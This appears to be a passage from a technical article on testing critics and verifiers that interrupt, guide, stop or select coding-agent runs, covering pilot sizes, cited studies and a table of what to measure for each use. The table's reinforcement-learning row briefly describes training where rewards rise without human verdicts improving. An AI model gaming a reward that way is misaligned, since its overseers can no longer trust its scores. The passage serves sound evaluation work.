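The prediction was right, but the pilot was too small to establish it. The published rates are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, of which 16 succeeded and 134 failed. In that case, the interruptions would have recovered 16 of the failures and disrupted 9 of the successes, a net gain of 7 successes. The 95% interval for that gain is about −2 to +11 percentage points, even if all the runs are independent. With only 16 successes, the disruption rate could be anywhere from 33% to 77%.

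To choose a pilot size, a team can estimate the share of tasks whose outcome changes when it turns interruptions on. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a net change is

N = share whose outcome changes × (2.8 / net change)²

If 15% of outcomes change, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 470 tasks. A 50-task pilot would reliably detect only changes of about 15 points or more, such as a drop from 64% to 38%.

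The team should also run the agent twice without interruptions to see how many of the apparent recoveries and disruptions would happen anyway. Agents often fail a task once and solve it the next time.

#### Why prediction isn't enough

Better predictions would have helped Vasudev and colleagues' agents only a little. Interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have gained 4 to 8 points on the question-answering benchmark. Always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have gained 7 to 11 points. In every disruption they examined, the critic interrupted an already correct run in its first two steps. In one, the agent had the right answer immediately but ran out of steps without submitting it after the critic interrupted three times. Waiting until the third step to interrupt recovered 2 to 3 points.

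Stopping a run and starting again helps when the agent was unlucky on a task it can usually solve, but most failures may be on tasks it rarely solves. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Nine in ten failures are then on hard issues, where a retry succeeds only 10% of the time. A predictor that recognizes hard issues would therefore trigger retries on the issues where they are least likely to succeed.

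Real predictors seem to behave this way. Shi and Assunção trained 18 versions of their predictors on 3,492 coding-agent runs, each using the first 10 to 40 steps of a run. After they accounted for issue difficulty and the model used, none of the versions measurably improved the prediction. The predictors were simple text classifiers and a small language model, so a stronger verifier might improve the prediction.

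Stopping bad runs early can also free compute for other work. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench tasks under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors that could end a run after five turns. The monitors increased the number of tasks solved only when their within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but existing early monitors had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. Using the budget on tasks that looked easier to solve worked better than stopping runs.

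Guidance may be more likely to help an agent than a bare warning. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to read a coding agent's work every five or ten steps, identify any serious mistakes and suggest a general direction, without writing commands or code. The critics raised the solve rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points.

Some of these agents failed very often, including one that solved only 8.8% of tasks on its own, which makes the break-even condition easier to meet. The critics also reminded agents to submit their work when they were running out of steps. But training also helped, since an untrained critic of the same size helped less. Gandhi and colleagues haven't shown that every agent benefits from detailed advice. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation tailored to the task,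 Qwen-3-8B did better than with the warning, but MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell further, from 37% to 25%. A team therefore has to test the guidance and the agent together.

### Matching the use to the evidence

The table lists what a team should measure for each use. One of these uses, choosing which work people should review, is a good place to start because a person still makes the decision. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping a person involved and treating the critic's score as one signal among several.

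| Use | What to measure | Cheap pilot | Reason to withhold the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing work for human review | Share of failures among the lowest-scoring segments | Review the 100 lowest-scoring segments and 100 random ones | A model that sees only the request finds as many failures |
| Selecting training data | Share of successes among the selected segments, by type of task | Fine-tune a small agent several times on selected segments and on random ones containing code | The gain is no larger than the difference between repeated runs |
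| Best-of-N selection | Success rate of the chosen attempt, at the planned N | Have engineers compare chosen and random attempts at 100 requests | The gain disappears when all attempts come from one backbone |
| Early stopping | Precision at the planned threshold, and average number of attempts | Replay recorded attempts in random order | A stronger backbone gives a larger gain for the same cost |
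| Reinforcement learning | Within-task AUC on the current agent's attempts, and whether scoring errors vary between those attempts | Do a short training run and have people judge the attempts with the highest rewards | Rewards rise but human verdicts don't improve |
| Stopping bad runs | Within-task AUC at the point of stopping | Replay recorded runs under a fixed token budget | Spending the same budget on easier tasks solves more |
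| Interrupting or guiding an agent | Recovery and disruption rates, and the net change in success | Run the same tasks with interruptions, and twice without | The failure rate is below the break-even point, or the pilot can't rule out a serious loss |
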